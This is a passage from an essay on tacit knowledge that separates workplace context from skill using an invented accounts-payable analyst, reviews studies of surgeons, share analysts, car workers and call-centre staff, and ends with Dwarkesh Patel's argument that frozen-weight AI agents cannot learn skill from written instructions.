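The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is a face, which people can pick out from thousands without being able to explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he had discussed how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. The curve needed to correct a given lean gets gentler with the square of the speed, so at twice the speed it is a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

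Polanyi's claim is about what skilled people can report. Someone else may be able to report more, as Polanyi did when he wrote down the rule for riding a bicycle. Ball players also misreport what they do. They believe they watch the ball the whole way, but they move their eyes ahead to where it is going to be. A coach who relied only on interviews with them would write a false manual, but could write an accurate one by filming their eyes. Similarly, the analyst's account of how she spots a bad invoice is evidence about her method but may be incomplete or wrong.

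In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins set out two further types of tacit knowledge alongside the relational type, which people could put into words.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collins's main example is riding a bicycle. People cannot ride by Polanyi's rule because they cannot calculate fast enough while falling over. Collins notes that where gravity is very weak, a bicycle would topple slowly and a rider might have time to follow the rule. The limit is a human one, and a fast enough machine could ride by the rule. Apart from typing, very little of the analyst's work is of this type.

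Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part in it. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding it in traffic, where the rider has to understand what a driver's glance means and what people in that city expect of cyclists. Those expectations differ between places and keep changing, and no list of them would cover every situation. The equivalent at the accounts desk is knowing how firmly to write to a supplier who has made the same mistake three times. Part of this is context about the supplier and the history. The rest is judgment, the ability to extend a shared practice to a case nobody has discussed.

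Collins thought collective knowledge was the hard kind for machines to acquire, because machines do not live in a society. He wrote before large language models, which learn from a very large record of people writing to one another. That record must contain some collective knowledge, since it includes many letters to suppliers who have made mistakes, but it is less clear how much.

### When judgment is reliable

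Experience doesn't always produce good judgment. Psychologists once disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions within seconds without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment. Kahneman and Klein (2009) wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to find out where they differed, and they largely agreed.

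They adopted Herbert Simon's explanation of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back stored information, and that information supplies the answer. An expert can only have learned to do this reliably if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough. Cues that a person can pick up have a stable relationship with what happens next, or with the results of what the person does.
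- The person has had enough chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Chess meets both conditions, and so does much of firefighting and nursing. Picking individual shares and forecasting political events years ahead do not, however long someone has done them. An environment can be uncertain and still regular. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable and the player can learn them.

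The analyst's three skills differ in the feedback they give her. Reconciling gives excellent feedback, because she learns within the hour whether the statement agrees with the ledger. Escalation gives reliable feedback on only one kind of mistake. She will soon hear about it if she takes a trivial problem to her manager, but she may never find out if she settles something herself that the manager should have seen.

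Her eye for suspicious invoices is the most doubtful of the three. She can quickly check by phone whether an invoice she stopped was genuine. But she gets no such feedback on the invoices she pays, and a padded bill from a real supplier might never come to light. Frauds are also rare, so in twelve weeks she may not have seen one. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often expert in only some parts of their job. They give the example of auditors, who may be expert in hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse with signs of fraud. Her confidence would not show that she has the skill, since people can feel just as sure when their intuitions are worthless.

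Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, by examining their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients. The analyst could make a milder mistake of this kind if she delays payment to an unfamiliar supplier, the supplier gives up calling, and she takes the silence as proof of fraud.

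Kahneman and Klein also discuss cases where experts use real cues that they cannot describe. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about individual cases and identified a set of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. The nurses' knowledge of the cues could therefore be written down, even though it had not been. A trainee who reads the list still has to learn what each cue looks like on a real baby and how much it matters when the others are absent.

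A written rule may do better than the expert where the cues are only weakly related to the outcome. Simple formulas often beat human judges in these cases because they apply the same weights every time. If the analyst judges fraud by a few weak signs, such as new bank details, a round total and an amount just under the threshold, a checklist that scores them might outperform her. Her judgment is hardest to replace where there are many strong cues whose importance depends on the case.

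### What practice gives a person

These accounts suggest that practice produces four separate gains, which need not come together:

- Speed. The analyst does the same steps in less time, because she no longer has to recall each instruction and because several steps have become one.
- Freed attention. The steps take up less of her working memory, so she can notice other things while she does them.
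- Finer discrimination. She can tell apart cases that look the same to a newcomer, such as a rounding error and an exchange-rate difference.
- Better weighting of cues. When signs conflict, she gives each one about the importance it deserves. An amount just under the threshold means little if it comes from a supplier she has paid every month at the same price, and a lot if the bank details changed yesterday.

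Repetition alone makes people faster and frees their attention. To make finer distinctions, they need practice on varied cases, and to weigh evidence better, they need to find out how those cases ended. An analyst who reconciled the same simple statement every day for a year would become very fast but learn almost nothing about when to worry. Ryle made a related distinction between drill, which produces habits that need no thought, and training, which teaches people to judge and correct their own performance.

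## How to tell context from skill

Someone who sees the analyst stop a bad invoice in week twelve can't tell whether she knows something about that supplier or has become better at weighing the signs. To find out, they have to change who does the work (the handover test), where she does it (the relocation test) or which case she gets (the new-case test).

### The three tests

In the handover test, the analyst gives her notes to a stranger who is as able as she was on her first morning, and her manager measures how much of her improvement the stranger gets from them. If the stranger were an experienced bookkeeper, the manager would wrongly credit the notes with skill the bookkeeper already had.

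This test measures what notes can pass on, which is most context and a little skill, such as how to change a light bulb. A failed handover shows only that these notes didn't pass on the gain, and better notes might have. In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Similarly, the analyst might write "check that the bank details look right" even though she could list exactly what she checks if a colleague pressed her for examples.

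The relocation test moves the worker to another employer, where she keeps her skill and her general knowledge of the occupation but loses the use of her context. English hospitals run something like this test whenever they hire locums, temporary doctors who may stay for a single shift. In a survey of NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, *The use of locum doctors in the NHS* found that 82% rated locums about the same as permanent doctors at avoiding prescribing errors. But half said continuity of care was worse with locums, and 31% said locums were worse at following the organisation's policies and guidelines. We would expect this if doctors keep their knowledge of drugs when they move but have to learn the local rules at each hospital. These are opinions, however, and in a similar survey, *Locum doctors in English general practices*, clinical and non-clinical staff differed significantly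 on several of the same questions. Robust evidence on how safely locums practise is scarce, according to *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors*.

Workers can also do worse after a move without having left any context behind. The new employer may want a different mix of skills, as Lazear argued, or the earlier improvement may have been in the workplace rather than the worker. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, found that workers at a car assembly plant did not retain most of the knowledge the plant gained. Similarly, if the kitchen-fittings company bought matching software in week six, some of the analyst's speed would come from the software, and she would lose it when she left. Context can also survive a move if, for example, her next employer buys from the same packaging supplier.

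The new-case test gives the learner a problem of a familiar kind that no earlier case or note covers. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt and its administrator asks for payment into a different account. The analyst has never had such a case, so she can't remember the answer. If she handles it well, she is using skill, and probably judgment.

She might still fail because she lacks a fact, such as whether the company owes that supplier anything, so the test is fair only if she first gets every relevant fact. It is also hard to decide what counts as the same kind of problem. If the new case is too much like an old one, she may solve it from memory, and if it is too different, even a skilled worker will fail. *Writing Knowledge Transfer* describes how the psychologist Edward Thorndike found in the early twentieth century that training in one task did not necessarily improve performance in another,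 even a closely related one. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) therefore proposes a benchmark for AI that uses both new examples of puzzles the learner has practised and puzzles it has never met.

### The tests applied to the eight gains

The table shows the results one would expect for the analyst.

| Gain | Do her notes give it to a newcomer? | Does it survive a move? | Does it help with a new kind of case? |
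|---|---|---|---|
| Which haulage entry is live | Yes | No | No |
| The £5,000 threshold | Yes | No | No |
| The month-end freeze | Yes | No | No |
| The packaging supplier's double invoices | Yes | Only if the new employer uses that supplier | A little |
| The director's dislike of rounded figures | Mostly | No | A little |
| Faster reconciliation | A little | Mostly | Yes |
| Eye for suspicious invoices | Partly | Partly | Hard to say |
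| Sense of when to escalate | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The first three are clearly context. The analyst can know the threshold, for example, and still not know what to do when a supplier splits one order into two invoices of £3,000. Faster reconciliation is almost as clearly skill, though she would be slower for a week or two at a new company while she learned its ledger's layout.

The double invoices and the rounded figures are mostly context but involve a little skill. After learning about the packaging supplier's duplicates, the analyst may start checking every supplier for them, a habit she would take to her next job. A note about rounded figures is enough for most monthly summaries, but someone still has to judge whether the director would accept "about a third" in a covering email.

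The tests do not give a clear answer for the last two gains. At a new company the analyst would still distrust a sudden change of bank details, but she would not know which amounts fall just under the threshold there. It is also hard to score her on new frauds, because the ones she misses may never be discovered. Her sense of when to escalate combines a general idea of what is serious with knowledge of what her manager wants to hear about. After a move she would keep the general idea but have to learn the new manager's preferences.

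### An invented example

In this invented example, a company gives the same 100 invoices to four people and counts how many each handles to standard. Two are novices and two are experienced bookkeepers who have never worked there. One novice and one bookkeeper also get a file with everything an analyst could write down about the company.

| | Without the file | With the file | Effect of the file |
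|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Skilled outsider | 55 | 95 | +40 |
| Effect of skill | +15 | +25 | |

The file is worth 30 invoices to the novice and 40 to the skilled outsider. Skill is worth 15 invoices without the file and 25 with it. The difference is 10 whichever way the company works it out:

(95 − 55) − (70 − 40) = (95 − 70) − (55 − 40) = 10.

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on the level of the other.

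So the company can't divide the full gain of 55 invoices, from 40 to 95, into a share for context and a share for skill, because the shares depend on which the novice gets first, and neither order is more natural than the other. If the file comes first, it adds 30 and the skill adds 25, so context seems to account for 55% of the gain. If the skill comes first, it adds 15 and the file adds 40, so context seems to account for 73%.

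The size of the interaction also depends on whether the company measures gains in invoices or in percentages. The file improves the novice's result by 75% and the outsider's by 73%, so in percentages there is almost no interaction. The company could then say that the file multiplies anyone's output by about 1.75. But multiplying the effects doesn't split the 55 extra invoices into a share for context and a share for skill either.

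The interaction arises partly because people need skill to use a note. They have to realise that a note might exist, find it, understand it and see that it applies. Suppose the file says invoices above £5,000 need a second signature, and an invoice for £4,950 arrives from a supplier with new bank details. The novice looks up the rule, sees that the amount is under the limit and pays. The outsider reads the same rule and sees that someone might have chosen the amount to avoid the second signature.

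Context shows which skill a case calls for. When a second invoice arrives for the same cardboard boxes with a different reference number, an outsider without the supplier's file may suspect fraud and spend an hour competently investigating the supplier. With the file, she compares the purchase order numbers and finishes in a minute.

### Two imaginary workers

Suppose that every night an analyst forgets everything the job has taught her, including any improvement from practice, but she keeps notes containing everything anyone could have written down. Every morning she takes the handover test, with herself as the stranger. By week twelve she has all five of the gains that are context. Her notes may also include a few tricks, such as checking for credit notes first, which would improve her work a little. But she still does each reconciliation as if it were her first, and it takes most of a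 morning. She also gets no better at spotting suspicious invoices than a checklist can make her.

Her notes would also take too long to read. If they grow by one page a day and each page takes two minutes to read, after 250 working days she would need more than eight hours to read them all. She would have to look things up instead, and to know what to look up, she would have to recognise what sort of case she has.

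Unlike the imaginary worker, people with amnesia can usually still gain skill from practice, even if they don't remember practicing, as H.M.'s mirror drawing showed. The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* reports that memory aids can compensate for some of what patients with this severe memory disorder forget. A patient with a good notebook might come closer to matching the analyst than the imaginary worker would, because practice would still make the patient faster. A frozen-weight agent with external memory is more like the imaginary worker than the patient, though the agent starts with far more training and reads much faster. Patel makes his case about agents with a similar example, in which each new saxophone student has only written instructions to learn from.

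If the company gave the job to a different expert each day and nobody left notes, it would be repeating the relocation test daily. Each expert would reconcile quickly and could tell a rounding error from an exchange-rate difference, but would pay through dead ledger entries, post during the month-end freeze and send the director rounded figures. The experts would also miss anything that takes weeks to show, such as a supplier raising its prices by 1% with each delivery, unless one of them happened to compare old invoices.

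Locum doctors come close to this. Ferguson, Stringer and colleagues interviewed 130 people, including locums, patients and permanent staff, for *Locum doctor working and quality and safety* (2024). One locum, who had signed up with four hospitals, said each had a different store cupboard layout and paging code. A practice manager said that locums referred patients for procedures the practice does not refer for and prescribed drugs that were not its first choice, which left the permanent staff to tidy up. Another locum said that most take jobs below their grade because they don't know the hospital well, so some of their skill goes unused. Patients also have to supply the missing context. One patient in *'None of Them Know Me'* estimated that an appointment took 40 minutes with a locum and 10 to 15 with the regular doctor.

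A newcomer's ignorance can also help. One of Ferguson and colleagues' patients said a locum who did not know the patient's history ordered the right tests, which led to a change in lifelong medication. The daily expert at the accounts desk might query a payment that everyone in the department had stopped noticing.

### Expert systems and the moving line

People learn to state things that they once could not, so a gain that fails the handover test this year might pass it in ten years. Perhaps skill is only context that nobody has managed to write down yet. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s gave this objection real support. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applied it to new cases.

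The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who led some of the best-known projects, wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that an expert's knowledge is often private because "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." But he thought a second person could draw this knowledge out by patiently working through many specific problems with the expert. His group did so for PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers and a lung specialist used 100 cases to arrive at 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. One rule gave a combination of four measurements that strongly suggested emphysema. Sometimes the rules so far led logically to a wrong diagnosis that surprised the specialist, and the engineers then corrected the rules. On 150 cases not used to develop the rules, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the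 disease and on how close a match had to be. The work took less than 50 hours with the specialist.

Rules can even go beyond what experts can state. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose disease. A program derived a second set from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the system's first choice was correct 71.8% of the time with the rules from the descriptions and 97.6% of the time with the rules from the diagnosed cases.

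The objection is correct that the line between written and unwritten knowledge moves, but that line is different from the one between context and skill. PUFF's rules are about lungs in general. They worked on new patients and would presumably work in another hospital with the same equipment, whereas the code for paging a colleague would not. Writing the rules down changed the result of the handover test but not the results of the relocation and new-case tests. The objection does show that nobody can permanently settle which of the analyst's gains a stored record could supply, because the answer depends on how hard people have tried to write down what the analyst learned.

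Getting a specialist's knowledge into a program takes a lot of work. In 1977, Feigenbaum called this "the bottleneck problem" in building expert systems, and the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became common in the field. His group, as well as Michalski and colleagues, responded by having programs find the rules in data. In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) wrote that expert systems often performed at a world-class level, but only in narrow areas.

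Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced commercial expert systems from a 1987 catalogue and found that by 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. This is weak evidence that skill can't be written down, because Gill found that most of the short lives were due mainly to managerial problems, not technical or economic failure. Users did not accept the systems, companies changed priorities or lost the people who had built the systems, and the move from development to maintenance went badly.

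## What studies of workers show about the two kinds

Researchers have rarely set out to separate context from skill, but some have come close to running one of the three tests on workers, including soldiers, heart surgeons, share analysts, car workers and call-centre staff. Six of these studies give a rough idea of how much people gain from knowing a workplace and how much from practising the work.

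### How much of experience a written test picks up

If the accounts-payable analyst gets better mainly by finding things out, a written test about her job should pick up most of her improvement. If practice also gives her something she can't put into words, she should do better at the work than her test score predicts.

In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) combined four studies covering 1,474 people in military jobs. The data included each person's job experience, general ability, job knowledge, supervisor's rating and result on a work sample test, in which an examiner scores someone doing typical parts of the job.

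Their method was path analysis. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each supposed cause to each supposed effect, then uses the correlations in the data to estimate the strength of each arrow. In a simple version with three variables, the effect of experience on performance is

total effect = a × b + c,

where a is the effect of experience on knowledge, b is the effect of knowledge on performance among people with equal experience, and c is the effect of experience on performance among people with equal knowledge. The part that goes through knowledge is a × b. With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the total is 0.4, and three-quarters of it goes through knowledge.

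Experience had a large direct effect on job knowledge and a smaller one on performance in work samples. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on work sample performance, so experience improved people's work largely by adding to what they knew. Supervisors' ratings also depended far more on what people knew than on how they did in the work samples. The jobs were of medium complexity, and people had held them for two or three years on average.

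Job knowledge isn't the same as context, though. A test for people at many bases presumably covers mostly the occupation, such as the order in which to take an engine apart, which a soldier still knows after moving to another base. So the study shows little about how much of the gain was specific to one workplace. The study does suggest that people can state much of what they gain from experience. But the soldiers had learned it on the job, so a newcomer might not gain as much by reading it.

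Other research also links performance closely to knowledge. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reviewed hundreds of studies and reported that job knowledge in civilian jobs had a correlation of 0.8 with both ability and performance. If ability helped only by increasing knowledge, its correlation with performance would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Hunter found a higher correlation, so ability also helped in some other way. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge, then dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. The knowledge test predicted their performance better than the ability test did. The students had no employer to learn about, so this knowledge can't have been context in any ordinary sense.

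The main weakness of Schmidt and colleagues' study is that the results of a path analysis depend on which causal arrows the researcher draws. Hunter's *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (1983) set out two diagrams for the same 14 studies, one in which job knowledge influenced supervisors' ratings directly and one in which it did so only indirectly. A diagram can fit the data well and still be wrong. For example, people who do a job well may get more varied work and learn more as a result, in which case an arrow should also run from performance to knowledge.

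Experience is also hard to measure. Bet On It's *Work Experience and Job Performance* describes a 1995 review by Quiñones, Ford and Teachout, which distinguishes time spent in a job from the number of times someone has done a task. The analyst's experience could be measured as twelve weeks at the accounts desk or as sixty reconciliations, but a colleague with the same twelve weeks might have done only ten.

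### Experts in a second workplace

Heart surgeons in Pennsylvania provide something close to a relocation test. Most were contractors, and in a typical quarter about 30% of them operated at two or more hospitals. The nurses and technicians who worked with them usually had one employer. When people change jobs, it is hard to separate the effect of the move from what they learn over time, but a surgeon who works at two hospitals in the same quarter has the same general experience at both.

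Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied more than 38,000 heart bypass operations from 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Their measure of performance was whether the patient died in hospital, after allowing for how ill the patient was beforehand. Earlier research had shown that surgeons who operate more often lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano divided each surgeon's operations in the previous three months into those at the same hospital (H) and those at other hospitals (O). In simplified form, they estimated

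ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bH + cO + controls,

where p is the chance that the patient dies. If the benefit of practice were fully portable, an operation elsewhere would help as much as one at the same hospital, and b and c would be equal. In fact b was −0.0111 and c was −0.0007. Each extra operation at the same hospital went with about 1.1% lower odds of death. Each extra operation elsewhere went with less than 0.1% lower odds, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

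Context may explain this. A surgeon who often operates at one hospital learns how its nurses work and where it keeps its equipment, and teams that know one another well can operate with little talking. But surgeons who bring a hospital a lot of business may also be able to demand its best staff, so Huckman and Pisano added a rough measure of influence, each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. The benefit of practice at the same hospital fell by about a fifth. The difference between b and c also became less certain. If the two effects were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, up from 3%. In the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano call their evidence for familiarity preliminary.

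Individual cases can make the effect look larger than it is. One surgeon had an observed death rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 6.8% at another, but those rates come from one death in 143 operations and about five in 74. Huckman and Pisano chose him because the contrast was stark. They estimate that, in a more typical case, a surgeon with a death rate of 3% who does 60% of operations at one hospital would cut the rate to about 2.7% by doing all of them there.

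Every surgeon brought years of specialist training to each hospital, and the study measured only what a little extra recent practice added to it. The results therefore don't show that surgeons lose their skill when they change hospitals. Huckman and Pisano also couldn't tell whether a surgeon and a team had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start.

#### Share analysts who changed banks

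Share analysts study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that when star analysts changed employers, their performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda describes the data, which covered analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The size of the loss depended on the kind of move:

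- The decline was greatest for stars who moved to a firm with weaker capabilities and for those who moved alone.
- Stars who moved between firms with equal capabilities did worse for two years.
- Stars who moved to a stronger firm, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

Lost context could explain a two-year drop, since a star would need time to learn who does what at the new bank. It explains a five-year drop poorly, because most people would have learned this by then. The longer drop suggests that the old employer supplied something the new one did not, perhaps better research support. Stars who moved to stronger firms may also have lost context but gained enough support to make up for it.

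Workers who move with colleagues keep their knowledge of one another, the kind of knowledge that helped people who trained together to assemble radios. The colleagues also bring their own skill to the new firm, so the result does not separate context from skill.

Another weakness of the comparison is that stars did not move at random. A bank may hire a star just after an exceptional year, and the star's next year would probably be more ordinary even without a move. Stars who can persuade a whole team to follow them may also differ from those who leave alone.

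Some workers may lose much less when they move. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists, massage therapists and restaurant chefs can take their expertise and their devoted customers with them. A stylist whose customers follow her keeps part of her context, because she still knows how each of them likes their hair.

### Learning that stays in the factory

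At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, the workers helped the plant learn but did not retain most of what it learned. The plant made nearly 200,000 cars a year, and building a car took several hundred operations. According to NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012), a summary of the research by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the average defect rate halved each time the total number of cars built rose tenfold. As a formula, the defect rate after n cars is

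D(n) = D₁ × n^(−0.30),

where D₁ is the rate for the first car. By this formula, the rate at the 100,000th car would be a quarter of the rate at the 1,000th, and each doubling of output would cut defects by about 19%.

This has the same form as the power law for the analyst's reconciliations, but the workers' own practice does not seem to explain most of the improvement. When the plant added a second shift partway through the production year, that shift's defect rate started at roughly the level the first shift had reached by then. If the improvement had been mainly in what the first-shift workers had individually learned, the second shift should have started with many more defects and then gone through much the same learning.

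Levitt and colleagues' explanation is that workers noticed problems, and the plant's systems for measuring and improving production turned what they noticed into lasting changes. Suppose a worker finds that a door clip often fails to catch, and an engineer changes the tool that fits it. The next worker makes fewer mistakes without knowing there was a problem.

So an organisation can hold learning in better tools, layouts, checks and routines, as well as in its workers. Learning held this way is not part of any one person's context or skill. For example, the accounts department could set its software to block payments to the two dead haulage entries, so that a new analyst would avoid the mistake without knowing which entry was live.

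Workers on the second shift may also have learned from the first shift during training, so the comparison does not rule out that they brought something of their own. The evidence comes from one plant, where people repeated the same operations on nearly identical cars. An accounts department can change its software to prevent duplicate payments, but it can't as easily build in a sense of when to call the manager.

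### What experienced workers can pass on

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran something like a handover test in a call centre that sold television, phone and internet services. Calls were assigned to its human sales agents at random, so differences in their results did not come from some agents getting better customers. An agent at the 75th percentile still earned about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

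Managers and staff put this partly down to knowledge of sales techniques. The best sellers knew when to ask about a customer's needs, which products to combine and what else to offer callers who did not qualify for a promotion. To see whether they could pass this on, the researchers put 653 agents into pairs for four weeks in the summer of 2017. The control pairs saw their joint results on public display but received no further instructions. The other pairs had one of three treatments:

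- In the meetings group, partners filled in worksheets about their difficulties and wrote down each other's advice. Pairs who completed the worksheets could meet again over a free lunch.
- In the incentives group, partners earned rewards for raising their joint sales.
- The third group had both meetings and incentives.

| Treatment | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Revenue per call after the four weeks |
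|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24% higher | Still about 18% to 21% higher after 20 weeks |
| Incentives | 13% higher | No clear difference |
| Both | About the same as meetings alone | Still about 18% to 21% higher after 20 weeks |

The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020) reports an average gain from meetings of more than 15%. Incentives apparently made people try harder until the payments ended, while people seem to have learned something from the meetings. People with weak sales gained most when they had a strong partner. High performers also improved when they met other high performers.

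Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific knowledge, such as a new way to pitch a bundle, how to handle a credit check, or when to offer a discount. Others contained only encouragement, such as "stay positive". The agents whose worksheets recorded knowledge had the largest lasting gains.

Much of this knowledge was therefore unwritten. Agents already knew who the best sellers were, but some had been reluctant to approach them, and one described an "intimidation factor". The advice mixed context, such as how the company handles a failed credit check, with selling skill, such as knowing when to ask about a customer's needs.

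A conversation can teach more than notes because the listener can ask questions and the speaker can demonstrate. Management also believed that people kept sharing knowledge after the four weeks, so the later gains may not come entirely from those first meetings. The experiment assigned treatments by sales manager, and the 653 people were in only around 50 teams of about 13, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they had been assigned individually. In a commentary on the study, Bounds (2020) notes the researchers' caution that their results might not generalise beyond sales.

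#### Suggestions from an AI model

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a different way of passing on what experienced workers know. A large software company gave some of its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats and linked to the company's technical documents. The assistant's developer had trained the model on past conversations, labeled with their outcomes and whether the company rated the support worker as a top performer. The model could therefore learn habits of good support staff that nobody had written in a manual.

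The data covered 5,172 people and about three million chats. Staff received the assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because the developer could train only a few people at once. The researchers could therefore compare each person's change after receiving it with the change among colleagues who were still waiting. In a hypothetical example, if one person went from resolving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.4 while colleagues without the assistant went from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect would be 0.3 problems an hour.

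The average effect was also 0.3 more problems resolved per hour, an increase of 15%. People who had been in the job for less than a month resolved about 0.7 more an hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain on this measure. People who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that people who never had it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled staff resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats once they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

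Other experiments that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, on writing, coding, law exams and consulting, also found that AI helped weaker performers most. METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools, fits this pattern.

These gains could come entirely from the suggestions on the screen. A newcomer who copies a good reply looks like an experienced worker without having learned anything, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the improvement a learning curve. System outages helped them separate learning from copying. The assistant occasionally stopped making suggestions for a few minutes or hours, once because an engineer's test crashed it. They compared the length of chats during these outages with the length of the same workers' chats before they had the assistant.

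During outages, workers who had had the assistant for one month were not much faster than before they received it, but those who had had it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement came from workers who had followed its advice closely from the beginning. Those who had mostly ignored it were no faster during outages, even after long access. They saw the suggestions but did not try them on customers, so they may have missed the chance to learn how customers responded.

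The outage results are the study's best evidence that workers retained something, but they are also among its least precise. Outages were rare and may have hit unusual chats. Measured time savings were larger during outages (15% to 25%) than in normal periods (10% to 15%), and it is hard to believe that people worked better without help. The data for these chats also include how long each one took but not whether it solved the customer's problem.

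It is also unclear whether people had learned context, skill or both, because the study did not test them on either. They could have learned context, such as which version of the software tracks employees' hours on a business trip. They could also have learned a skill, such as asking more questions before deciding what was wrong, which would help at another company's support desk.

The assistant's benefits also varied with how often a problem came up. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, payroll and account access, by 14% for moderately rare topics, and by 11% for the rarest. After adjusting for how common a topic was overall, the researchers found that the assistant saved the most time on the topics each worker had seen least often (15%, compared with 10% for those the worker knew best). So the assistant's stored experience was most useful where workers had little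 of their own, provided the model had seen enough examples. This comes close to a new-case test for the worker, though not for the model.

### What the six studies add up to

| Study | Work | Period | Where most of the measured gain seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Military jobs | Two to three years' experience on average | Knowledge people can state, mostly about the occupation |
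| Huckman and Pisano | Heart surgery | Two years of operations | Familiarity with one hospital, with some influence |
| Groysberg and colleagues | Share analysis | Nine years of data | Context, colleagues and the employer's resources |
| Levitt and colleagues | Car assembly | About a year of production | The organisation |
| Sandvik and colleagues | Telephone sales | Four weeks, then 20 more | Advice that mixed context and skill |
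| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support by chat | Up to about five months with the assistant | Advice on screen, with some learning |

The studies of surgeons and share analysts give the strongest support for context, but both included only experts. When everyone being compared is highly skilled, differences in skill can explain little, and differences between workplaces look more important. If Huckman and Pisano had compared trained surgeons with first-year medical students, skill would have explained almost all the difference. In the two call centres, staff worked for the same company with the same products, so differences in technique were easier to see. Whether context or skill appears to matter more therefore depends heavily on who is being compared.

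The best evidence for skill is the improvement that lasted after help stopped, in the sales experiment and during the outages. But some of what lasted must have been facts about the company's products. All the studies that looked for knowledge that workers could state found a lot of it, which suggests that unwritten knowledge is common. None of them shows how much other knowledge couldn't be written down, because a worksheet or a written test can't record it.

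None of these studies directly measured the split between context and skill for knowledge work. Doing so would take results from novices and skilled outsiders, each with and without the file, as in the invented example with 100 invoices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closest, since they measured how advice affected both novices and experienced staff. But the experienced staff had spent more than a year at the company and already had its context, so they were not skilled outsiders. Huckman and Pisano studied skilled workers who were new or nearly new to a hospital, but their study had no novices and no file.

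Counting results is also harder in much office work than in these jobs. A researcher can count deaths, defects, sales or chats resolved, but not the bad invoices that nobody discovers. Groysberg and colleagues studied a kind of office work, but we can't tell from their performance measure whether a star did worse because they no longer knew whom to call or because the new bank gave them less support.

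A direct test would run the invoice example with real people and score all four groups every week on ordinary invoices and on new kinds of cases. It would be expensive, and people in different groups would talk to one another, which would spoil the comparison. The same experiment is easier with AI agents, because a researcher can start any number of copies from the same weights, give the file to half of them and keep the two halves from communicating.

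## The argument that agents lack practice

Dwarkesh Patel came to think that agents need practice after trying to use them for his podcast. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips worth posting and write essays with him one passage at a time. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, even though the jobs are short and involve only text, which should suit language models. He still paid a person to do the transcripts, because a person improves and learns what he likes.

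Patel compared the way users teach a model to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, and the teacher improves the instructions for the student after her. Patel thinks no instructions would ever be good enough, because a player has to learn by blowing, listening and adjusting.

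His argument has four premises:

1. Workers are valuable mainly for what they learn on the job.
2. Much of what they learn is skill.
3. Written instructions do not pass on skill.
4. A frozen-weight agent gets only written instructions.

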